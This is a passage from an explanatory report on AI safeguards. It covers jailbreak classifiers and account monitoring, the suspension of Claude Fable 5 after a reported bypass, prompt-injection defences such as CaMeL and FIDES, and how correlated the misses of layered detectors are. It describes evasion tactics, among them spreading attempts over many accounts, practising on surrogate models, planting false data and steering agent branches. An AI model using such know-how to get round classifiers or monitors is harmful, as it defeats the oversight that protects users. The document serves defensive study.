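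The clean result for the combined probe and classifier covers only bounty participants. In their May tests, Zhu and colleagues ran the institute's attack against what they call Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier for biology, and between 92% and 100% of harmful prompts got past it, depending on the Claude model. If that classifier was part of the combined system, specialists have probably broken the newest design as well.

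## Keeping a safeguard working after release

In many of the tests described so far, the developers left the classifier unchanged and nobody would have banned the attackers' accounts. A company that runs a live service can update its classifier and ban accounts when it notices an attack. It should notice one like the AI Security Institute's automated attack, which took 660,000 queries. A company that publishes its model's weights can't respond in these ways.

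### What a company can do while it runs the model

A guard that judges each exchange separately doesn't take an attacker's earlier attempts into account. A reader who asks a publisher's detective-novel chatbot where the vicar was on the night of the murder may just be curious. But if the reader rewords the question four hundred times in an afternoon, the publisher can tell from the log that the reader is trying to get past the guard, even if each wording looks innocent.

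A company can look for attackers by counting blocks per account. Suppose its guard blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. A customer who sends 1,000 of them will be blocked 0.5 times on average, and if blocks are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in a billion. An attacker testing the guard's limits might be blocked on half of their attempts and reach ten blocks after about 20. But blocks are not independent for a virologist, whose questions all share the vocabulary that triggers the guard. She could reach ten blocks in a morning, so a company that closes accounts automatically would close hers too.

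An attacker could respond by opening more accounts, but at 20 attempts each, 660,000 queries would require 33,000 accounts, which is a serious obstacle. A cleverer attacker would practise on a surrogate model and use the real service only when the attack was nearly ready, leaving little suspicious activity for monitoring to detect.

Monitoring also requires records, which customers may not want a company to keep. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company began requiring 30 days' retention of customer data with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so that it could study jailbreaks. It admits that this has hurt it somewhat with customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that monitors conversations stored on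 the customer's own systems, now in private testing with Salesforce, Stripe and others. Eligible customers can use the newest models with no retention until they adopt it.

Records also help a company learn who its attackers are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations into how attackers use AI and sorts the findings by a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

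| Measure | Attacker it stops | How the attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring many requests together | Someone who needs many attempts | Spread them over several accounts, or practise elsewhere |
| Closing accounts | Someone with few accounts | Open or steal others |
| Verifying users before giving them fuller access | Anonymous outsiders | Take over an approved account, or recruit its owner |
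| Retraining the classifier | Anyone relying on the known bypass | Alter the bypass or find a new one |
| Withdrawing the model | Everyone who depends on the service | Switch to another model |

### Retraining after a few examples

A company that discovers a bypass may have only one or two examples of it, too few to train a classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many more jailbreaks in the style of each example, then fine-tuned an input classifier on them. With one example of each strategy, this cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of more distant variants by a factor of more than 15.

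The gap between those two figures indicates what an attacker would target next. The experiment measured how fast a defender can fix a known weakness. It didn't measure how soon an attacker would find a new one, because the attacks came from a benchmark and nobody redesigned them after the retraining.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. SC Media reports that a public bounty before the release drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks. By the formula used earlier for clean records, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible with a rate of about one universal jailbreak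 every 330 hours.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls of its kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Checking the nationality of every user in an evening is much harder than verifying a few thousand security professionals who apply for access.

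A report by Amazon researchers led to the controls. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier against the technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. On 26 June, the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only.

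Anthropic believes the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have found in a harder program. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to the model.

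Calling the exploit "routine" also understates its seriousness. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of blocked uses that classifies developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", a category that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop. The safeguard therefore failed, even if the failure did no harm.

Critics disagreed about who had overreacted. The programmer Willison (2026) called the order "nuts" in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Just Security, which was more worried about the danger, had argued that safeguards work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous new abilities has them, including Chinese open-source ones. If that is right, withdrawing one model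 mainly inconveniences its customers.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If an attacker could get through 1% of the time and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A 99% block rate protects a service far better if the service closes accounts after repeated blocks. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it includes no figures.

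### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests on purpose

The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Some of this overblocking was deliberate, because Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless.

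Suppose a guard scores requests from 0 to 1, and a clearly harmful one scores 0.9. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 0.5. The disguised request scores 0.4, so it gets past a guard that blocks everything above 0.5 but not one that blocks everything above 0.2. The disguise would still get a borderline request that normally scores 0.3 past the stricter guard, so the attacker has a jailbreak, but it works only on borderline requests. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

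The drawback is that ordinary requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 also get blocked. At launch, the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic softens the effect by having a weaker model answer blocked requests.

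The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost every question blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier. Staff had consulted outside experts and rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. The new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, and people could now ask about symptoms or lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still of little use for professional research or drug development.

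Anthropic kept reducing these interruptions in later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users of Fable 5.1, released in September. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Fable 5.2, in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the biology measurements are comparable, the newest model blocks

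0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

or about a tenth as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

Better detection accounts for only part of the improvement in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company also changed its rules to let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Finding flaws in source code was most of what Amazon's bypass achieved in June. The rule change supports Anthropic's claim that the June finding was minor, but it also means that fewer blocks do not by themselves show that the guard has become more accurate.

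### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the draft follows the scoring system security teams already use for software vulnerabilities. Evaluators score a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, the same four criteria used in the Frontier Model Forum's November draft. Capability gain counts only what the jailbreak adds to existing tools. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and one that is already public gets the full score for discoverability.

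The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the last. Evaluators can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably be rated CJS-0.

The comparison with existing tools matters most. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any tool could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak scores zero. That makes sense for judging a single incident, because an attacker gains nothing by breaking a safeguard to get what is freely available. But if the whole industry uses this standard, the least protected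 capable model determines what counts as harmless for all the others.

The scale also matters when reading a company's claims. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The second statement would be true even if someone had found a jailbreak at CJS-3.

### Whether newer models take longer to break

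The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the institute broke both. Its later work on GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, for which it had inside information, again often took only hours.

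*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), from the security vendor 0DIN, claims a similar improvement. Hall reports that 130 jailbreaks already known to the company worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 before the suspension cut testing short. These counts have not been independently confirmed. They also come from replaying old attacks, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to find a new one.

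Within days of Fable 5's launch, another researcher publicly claimed to have broken it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. When the model returned, Anthropic invited researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. It does not appear to have published the number or severity of the submissions. There seems to be no publicly confirmed universal jailbreak for any version of Fable, but without the submission results this is weak evidence that the safeguards held. Anthropic's older HackerOne programme also aims to test whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks, and those results would be worth reporting too.

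### Has a repeatedly patched defence held?

If each version is judged separately, the original Fable 5's safeguards did not hold. Within three days of release, Amazon's researchers got the model to do something its classifiers were meant to block. The repaired version needs its own test. Judging versions separately is the better approach for anyone choosing a design.

A customer or regulator may care more about whether the service was ever open to serious misuse, and for how long. Suppose attackers find a new bypass on average T days after each repair, and the company takes D days to notice and fix it. The fraction of time for which somebody has a working bypass is

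D / (T + D)

If attackers find a new bypass an average of 30 days after each repair, a company that takes three days to make each repair leaves the service vulnerable 9% of the time, and one that takes 18 days leaves it vulnerable 38% of the time. On this view, a patched defence can hold if the bypasses are minor or the repairs are quick. Fable 5's record is reasonably good by this standard, but partly because the model was offline for most of the time Anthropic spent on the repair.

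The period in which a bypass can be used starts when an attacker finds it, not when the company learns of it, so a criminal who keeps quiet can have months of use. If the model's weights are published, that period never ends, because the company can't repair the copies people already have.

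## Building applications so that a fooled model can do little harm

Retraining a classifier helps only after someone notices a bypass. That may be too late for an assistant that can send email or pay bills, because nobody can recall a document once a stranger has it. A developer can instead assume that text planted by an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and build the application so that a fooled model can do little harm.

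Security by construction limits the harm a fooled model can do by putting ordinary software around it, such as a rule that the assistant may email only people in the user's address book. The rule still works when an attacker has fooled the model. Learned robustness, by contrast, depends on a trained model recognising or refusing the attack, and adaptive attackers have beaten most learned defences against prompt injection.

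### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. For example, a library's website might build a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types in the search box. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a book title can then make the database run it.

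Programmers largely solved SQL injection with prepared statements. The website first sends the database a command with a blank where the title should go, then sends the visitor's text separately. Because the database has already parsed the command, it can only look the text up as a title.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) points out that language models have no equivalent, because following instructions in ordinary language is what makes them useful. Marks around outside text are no substitute, because the model has to interpret the marks too.

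The application around the model can still use the method that protects databases from injection attacks, which is to set the command before any untrusted text arrives.

### How CaMeL handles a request

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In that pattern, a privileged model gets the user's request and the tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by label, so it can tell the application to display "summary 1" without seeing the summary.

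Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this pattern. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

In CaMeL, the privileged model reads only this request and writes a program. In simplified form, the program is:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
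address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter with no AI in it then runs the program line by line. When it reaches `ask_reader`, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores the answer. It also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

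Suppose someone with access to the notes has planted a false address, and the quarantined model returns it as Bob's. With the dual-model pattern alone, the document goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model followed its plan and never saw the address. In CaMeL, the interpreter holds tags like the following when it reaches the last line.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
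|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that everyone at the meeting can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, under a name taken from the notes | The user and Bob |

The policy for `send_email` might require a trusted recipient, meaning an address that the user typed or already has as a contact. It might also require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. The planted address fails both checks, so the interpreter stops before sending anything and can ask the user what to do.

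The interpreter never checks whether the notes look suspicious, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording them. It would also block a genuine new address for Bob, because a genuine address has the same tags as a false one.

### What the design guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the program or change the order of its steps, and that no value reaches a tool in a way the policy forbids. These guarantees hold even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers, but they require an honest request from the user and an interpreter without bugs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that every action must pass through the checks and that the developer must classify trusted sources correctly.

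An attacker can still do a lot of harm within those limits, for example by making the content false. If a user asks the model to email today's schedule to her boss, a planted calendar entry can't redirect the email, but it can change the schedule he receives.

An attacker can also cause the application to choose the wrong action among those it permits. Suppose Bob himself edits the notes, keeping his own address but replacing the document's name with that of a salary list. He is a trusted recipient, so only the rule about who may read the attachment can stop him, and it won't if somebody once gave him access to the whole folder.

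Information can leak through side channels, which reveal a secret without sending it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes leaks through errors, timing and the number of times a program repeats a step. If a program visits a public web page once for each unpaid invoice, whoever runs the page can count the invoices.

The policies can also be wrong. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies and is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to do so.

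Finally, users who get constant requests for approval may start agreeing to everything, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the same problem for assistants that operate a computer. Unnecessary requests therefore make the necessary ones less effective as a protection.

### Where to put locks and approvals

Some of these choices can be proved right or wrong. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to analyse 25 small example agents. It compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and rules, but whose model never obeys planted text. An agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't.

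This standard allows useful disclosure. If a calendar assistant tells anyone who requests a meeting when its owner is free, an attacker who gets the same information through planted text learns nothing extra. The assistant fails the standard if it also sends a password reset code, because the reference agent would never do that.

Dongol proves that an agent meets the standard if it permanently gives up every tool that planted text could misuse by the time it first reads untrusted text. The proof covers planted instructions that each trigger a single action. The timing matters because an agent that reads an email and then a secret before giving up its email tool can still send the secret.

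His analysis of approvals is the most useful part for a designer. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and her approval lets the assistant send any one email. If the model follows a planted instruction first, it can use her approval to send private data, and the software then blocks her reply. If her approval covers only the exact message she saw, the model can't use it to send anything else. Even then, someone who can measure when the reply leaves may learn whether a secret matches it.

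These proofs don't cover planners that misunderstand the user, or planted text that makes an agent act harmfully without leaking anything. They also don't measure usefulness, and Dongol notes that software that blocks every action would pass.

### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also relies on labels, but its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a named variable, so the planner can pass it on without reading it.

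Information-flow control is the general name for tracking data in this way. If a value z depends on x and y, its labels are

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If each file's readers can also edit it, all four people could have influenced the summary.

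FIDES uses these labels to enforce two rules. A consequential action must come from a planner that has read only trusted data, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule limits what a successful prompt injection can reveal, though it doesn't prevent injection by itself.

A planner sometimes has to know what untrusted text contains. If a user asks the assistant to create calendar events from meeting requests in her email, the next action depends on the email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show the planner that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. A choice among k options carries at most log₂(k) bits, so a choice among eight actions gives the attacker at most three bits.

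*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such exceptions need careful review because they deliberately relax the guarantee. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something confidential.

### Simpler patterns for narrower applications

A developer may not need an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) describes six designs based on one principle: once a model has read untrusted text, the application must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with consequences.

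| Pattern | How it limits the model | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Ask, as the user, for any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading outside text | Change the content, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a very limited answer | Get one document misclassified |
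| Dual model | The planner handles outside text only by reference | Change the values that the planner passes on |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program, where the policy allows it |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

Map-reduce limits harm by restricting what the model that reads each file can output. Suppose an assistant searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, an attacker who plants a malicious file can at worst get that file sent to accounts, which they could also do with a fake invoice.

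### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and planted instructions meant to divert the agent. According to the revised version of its paper, CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later papers often cite 67%, the figure from the first version.

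CaMeL completed fewer tasks in an outside test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing design, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). The adapter may have caused some of the failures, and developers of a rival have little reason to tune CaMeL well. Still, the gap between 30% and 77% suggests that CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on the setup.

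Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The middle column shows a simple agent that obeys the same kind of rules but can't hide untrusted data in variables.

| | No defence | Simple agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |
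| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted data recovers some of the usefulness lost to the rules, but the overall loss is large. Part of that loss comes from the model's difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The rules are necessary, since 21 injections succeeded when the researchers switched them off.

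The zeros for FIDES exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic checker counted as successful. Costa and colleagues reclassified them by hand, partly because they don't count attacks that only alter text. They also marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. This gives a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use. The attacks were also a fixed set, so no attacker had searched the labels for mistakes.

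### Assistants that use a screen

CaMeL's approach suits tools with clear names and purposes. An assistant that looks at a screen and clicks seems to need a different approach, because it usually chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that screens are predictable enough for a planner to work without ever seeing them. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a login page or a cookie notice, and a quarantined model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo.

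The planner kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a test of realistic computer tasks, when allowed five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks, apparently those an undefended Claude agent had solved, the protected version solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A smaller model scored 24.4% without protection. With protection, it scored 22% on the first attempt and 29% when allowed three attempts.

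Planted text can't add a click to the plan, but it can affect which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, someone who controls an advertisement might get the quarantined model to mistake it for part of the page, so that the agent clicks it. A policy is little help here because a click at a point on the screen, unlike a call to `send_email`, has no fixed effect. It might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but their attacks still succeeded.

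### Independent attacks and use in products

The most informative outside attack on CaMeL planted false data instead of instructions. The attack, described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), left the agent working on the user's task but made it rely on the attacker's false data. The attacker needed only to post content the agent would read and to know the format in which the agent receives data.

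| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with its strict setting | 0% |

This shows that planted text can turn a CaMeL agent against its user in the normal setting, though it doesn't contradict CaMeL's guarantee, which never covered false content. The strict setting, which also tracks data that only influenced which steps ran, stopped every attack. However, Choi and colleagues appear to have used a fixed set of attacks, and stricter tracking presumably blocks more legitimate work.

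Looser adaptations of CaMeL and FIDES did worse. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that type commands into a computer's shell, and found no measurable drop in successful attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. The likely reason is that a shell, like a mouse, is a single tool that can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a useful rule for it. *A2M* (2026) tested a control modelled on FIDES on one model, and between 11.1% and 22.9% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the attack's goal.

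The same experiment tested attacks that run up an agent's costs. The control reduced the increase from about 32 times the normal cost to nine times. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that they generally do not address this kind of harm.

There is little public evidence that products use these designs. Google and Microsoft researchers have released code for CaMeL and FIDES, but this doesn't show that any popular assistant runs on them. Choi and colleagues found exploitable weaknesses in six real agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and concluded that current agents do not isolate trusted from untrusted data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

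Overhead and inconvenience probably explain some of the delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that a CaMeL assistant reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds, because it calls the quarantined model for each one. Developers also have to write a policy for each tool and know in advance what form its results will take. The second requirement is awkward when agents work with one another, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines. In its tests, protecting a single agent substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, and extending the protection to several agents reduced it somewhat further.

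### Whether the loss of flexibility is worth it

People want assistants that can act on what they read. If a user asks an assistant to do the tasks on her to-do list, a planner that never reads the list can't write the program. Costa and colleagues classify over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, but at most 10% of its office and travel tasks. AgentDojo may therefore overstate how useful these designs are if real work is less predictable than its tasks. On the more open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than without one.

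The strongest reply comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), who ran adaptive attacks against ten defences on five models in *AutoDojo*. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user asked the model to follow instructions in outside text, as with the to-do list. If an attacker can edit the list, neither a trained model nor a set of rules can reliably tell the user's entries from the attacker's unless the software records who wrote each one. Nobody yet knows how to offer safely much of the flexibility that CaMeL gives up.

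Learned defences preserve more of an application's usefulness, but they have a poor record. Five defences stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks on one small GPT-4o model. When Ma and colleagues adapted the attacks, only Progent, which restricts tool calls with written rules, still held. PIGuard, a trained detector, had let no fixed attacks through but let through 28% of the adapted ones. Rules can also fail if they fit the tools badly. When the INFUSE researchers adapted Progent to the shell, it did not measurably reduce attacks, and it cut completed tasks by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models where they measured this.

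The right choice depends on what the assistant can do. If it can move money or send confidential files, losing a third of its tasks seems worthwhile to guarantee that a stranger's email can't trigger a payment. If it only drafts text that the user will read, the restrictions protect much less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and advise developers to build narrower ones.

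### Why this doesn't stop a user who is the attacker

CaMeL trusts the user's request and writes whatever program the request needs. If the user asks for help making a nerve agent, there is no planted text to isolate, and the answer breaks no rule about who may read it because it goes to the person who asked. The interpreter can restrict which tools a user may call, but that does not prevent harm that comes from the answer itself.

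If an honest user pastes in text from a malicious website, CaMeL treats it as her own words, which can cause a milder version of the problem. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, but this has the usual weakness of detectors.

Only very narrow applications escape this limit. The publisher of detective novels could use the action selector and have its chatbot choose from fifty answers that an editor wrote in advance. If none of them includes a murderer's name, no prompt can make the chatbot reveal one. But the chatbot also couldn't discuss anything the editor hadn't thought of.

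## Combining safeguards

A company that worries about both malicious users and planted instructions needs safeguards against each. A design like CaMeL doesn't stop a malicious user, and a classifier that blocks weapons questions won't stop a planted instruction to forward an email. Developers also stack several safeguards against the same kind of attack, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. This helps less when the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

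### What a second layer is worth

Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second detector misses 5% of the attacks that got past the first, so together they miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Developers often rely on this multiplication without checking it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

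If the misses are correlated, the multiplication gives too low a figure. For two detectors with the same miss rate m, and a correlation ρ that runs from 0 (independent misses) to 1 (identical misses), the rate at which both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation | Attacks that both detectors miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 86% |
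| 0.43 | 2.3% | 54% |
| 1 | 5% | None |

At a correlation of 0.43, the second detector still catches over half of what the first one misses, so it may be well worth having. But a developer who assumed the detectors were independent would underestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of about nine.

### Language models overlap more with each other than with fixed rules

The 0.43 comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which measured how often safeguards for agents miss the same dangerous actions. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 text patterns. The others were language-model judges that read each action and decided whether to allow it.

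| Pair | Missed separately | Expected together if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into a number of independent layers. If independent layers each miss a fraction g of attacks, n of them together miss gⁿ, so

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

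where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. Under a stricter count, which treats an action referred to a human as a miss, every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge between 1.9 and 2.1. Buying the judges from different companies helped little. An OpenAI judge paired with a DeepSeek one was worth about 1.3.

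A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the rules, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

However, a safeguard that fails independently of the others adds little if it misses much of what it should block. On one set of actions, mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure, the rules missed 53% of those they should have blocked. On another team's collection of risky code, the rules' misses also overlapped considerably with the judges'. None of these tests used attacks adapted to the safeguards, and someone who has read the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The figure of two layers therefore applies to ordinary mistakes and unprepared attackers.

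### Why layers miss the same attacks

Two detectors trained on the same collection of jailbreaks are likely to miss the same new ones, even if different companies built them. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different sources can also share design choices and evaluation methods.

Layers can also share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models had the same developer or base architecture. Errors were also more correlated among more accurate models, so switching to more accurate detectors may mean that each misses less but that their remaining misses overlap more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that hiring a separate team or supplier no longer ensures independence if both rely on the same underlying model.

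*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) counts refusal training, unlearning and other ways of hardening a model as a single layer, even when a developer combines them. This is a useful warning against judging protection by the number of techniques, but it is too strict if two techniques in the same model stop different attacks, as filtering and circuit breaking do.

The third cause is that some attacks are hard for every detector to recognise. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the largest pattern in the errors of a group of language-model judges accounted for 29% of the variation, and it corresponded almost exactly to how many judges got an item wrong. Yang estimated that shared difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how difficulty is measured. The rest may come from something the judges have in common, but the data can't establish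 that.

A second safeguard is more likely to catch attacks that the first one misses if the two rely on different evidence. For this reason, Anthropic pairs a probe, which reads the model's activations, with a classifier, which reads text.

### How a tester can measure the overlap

To find out whether two layers miss the same prompt, a tester has to send identical prompts to every layer and record each verdict, even when an earlier layer would have blocked the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that attacking each layer separately and comparing which harmful requests get through doesn't measure this, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each layer. Neither test replaces attacking the complete system.

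They did all three with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. These included two probes and a separate classifier, the guard model. The attacks were automated and adapted to each safeguard.

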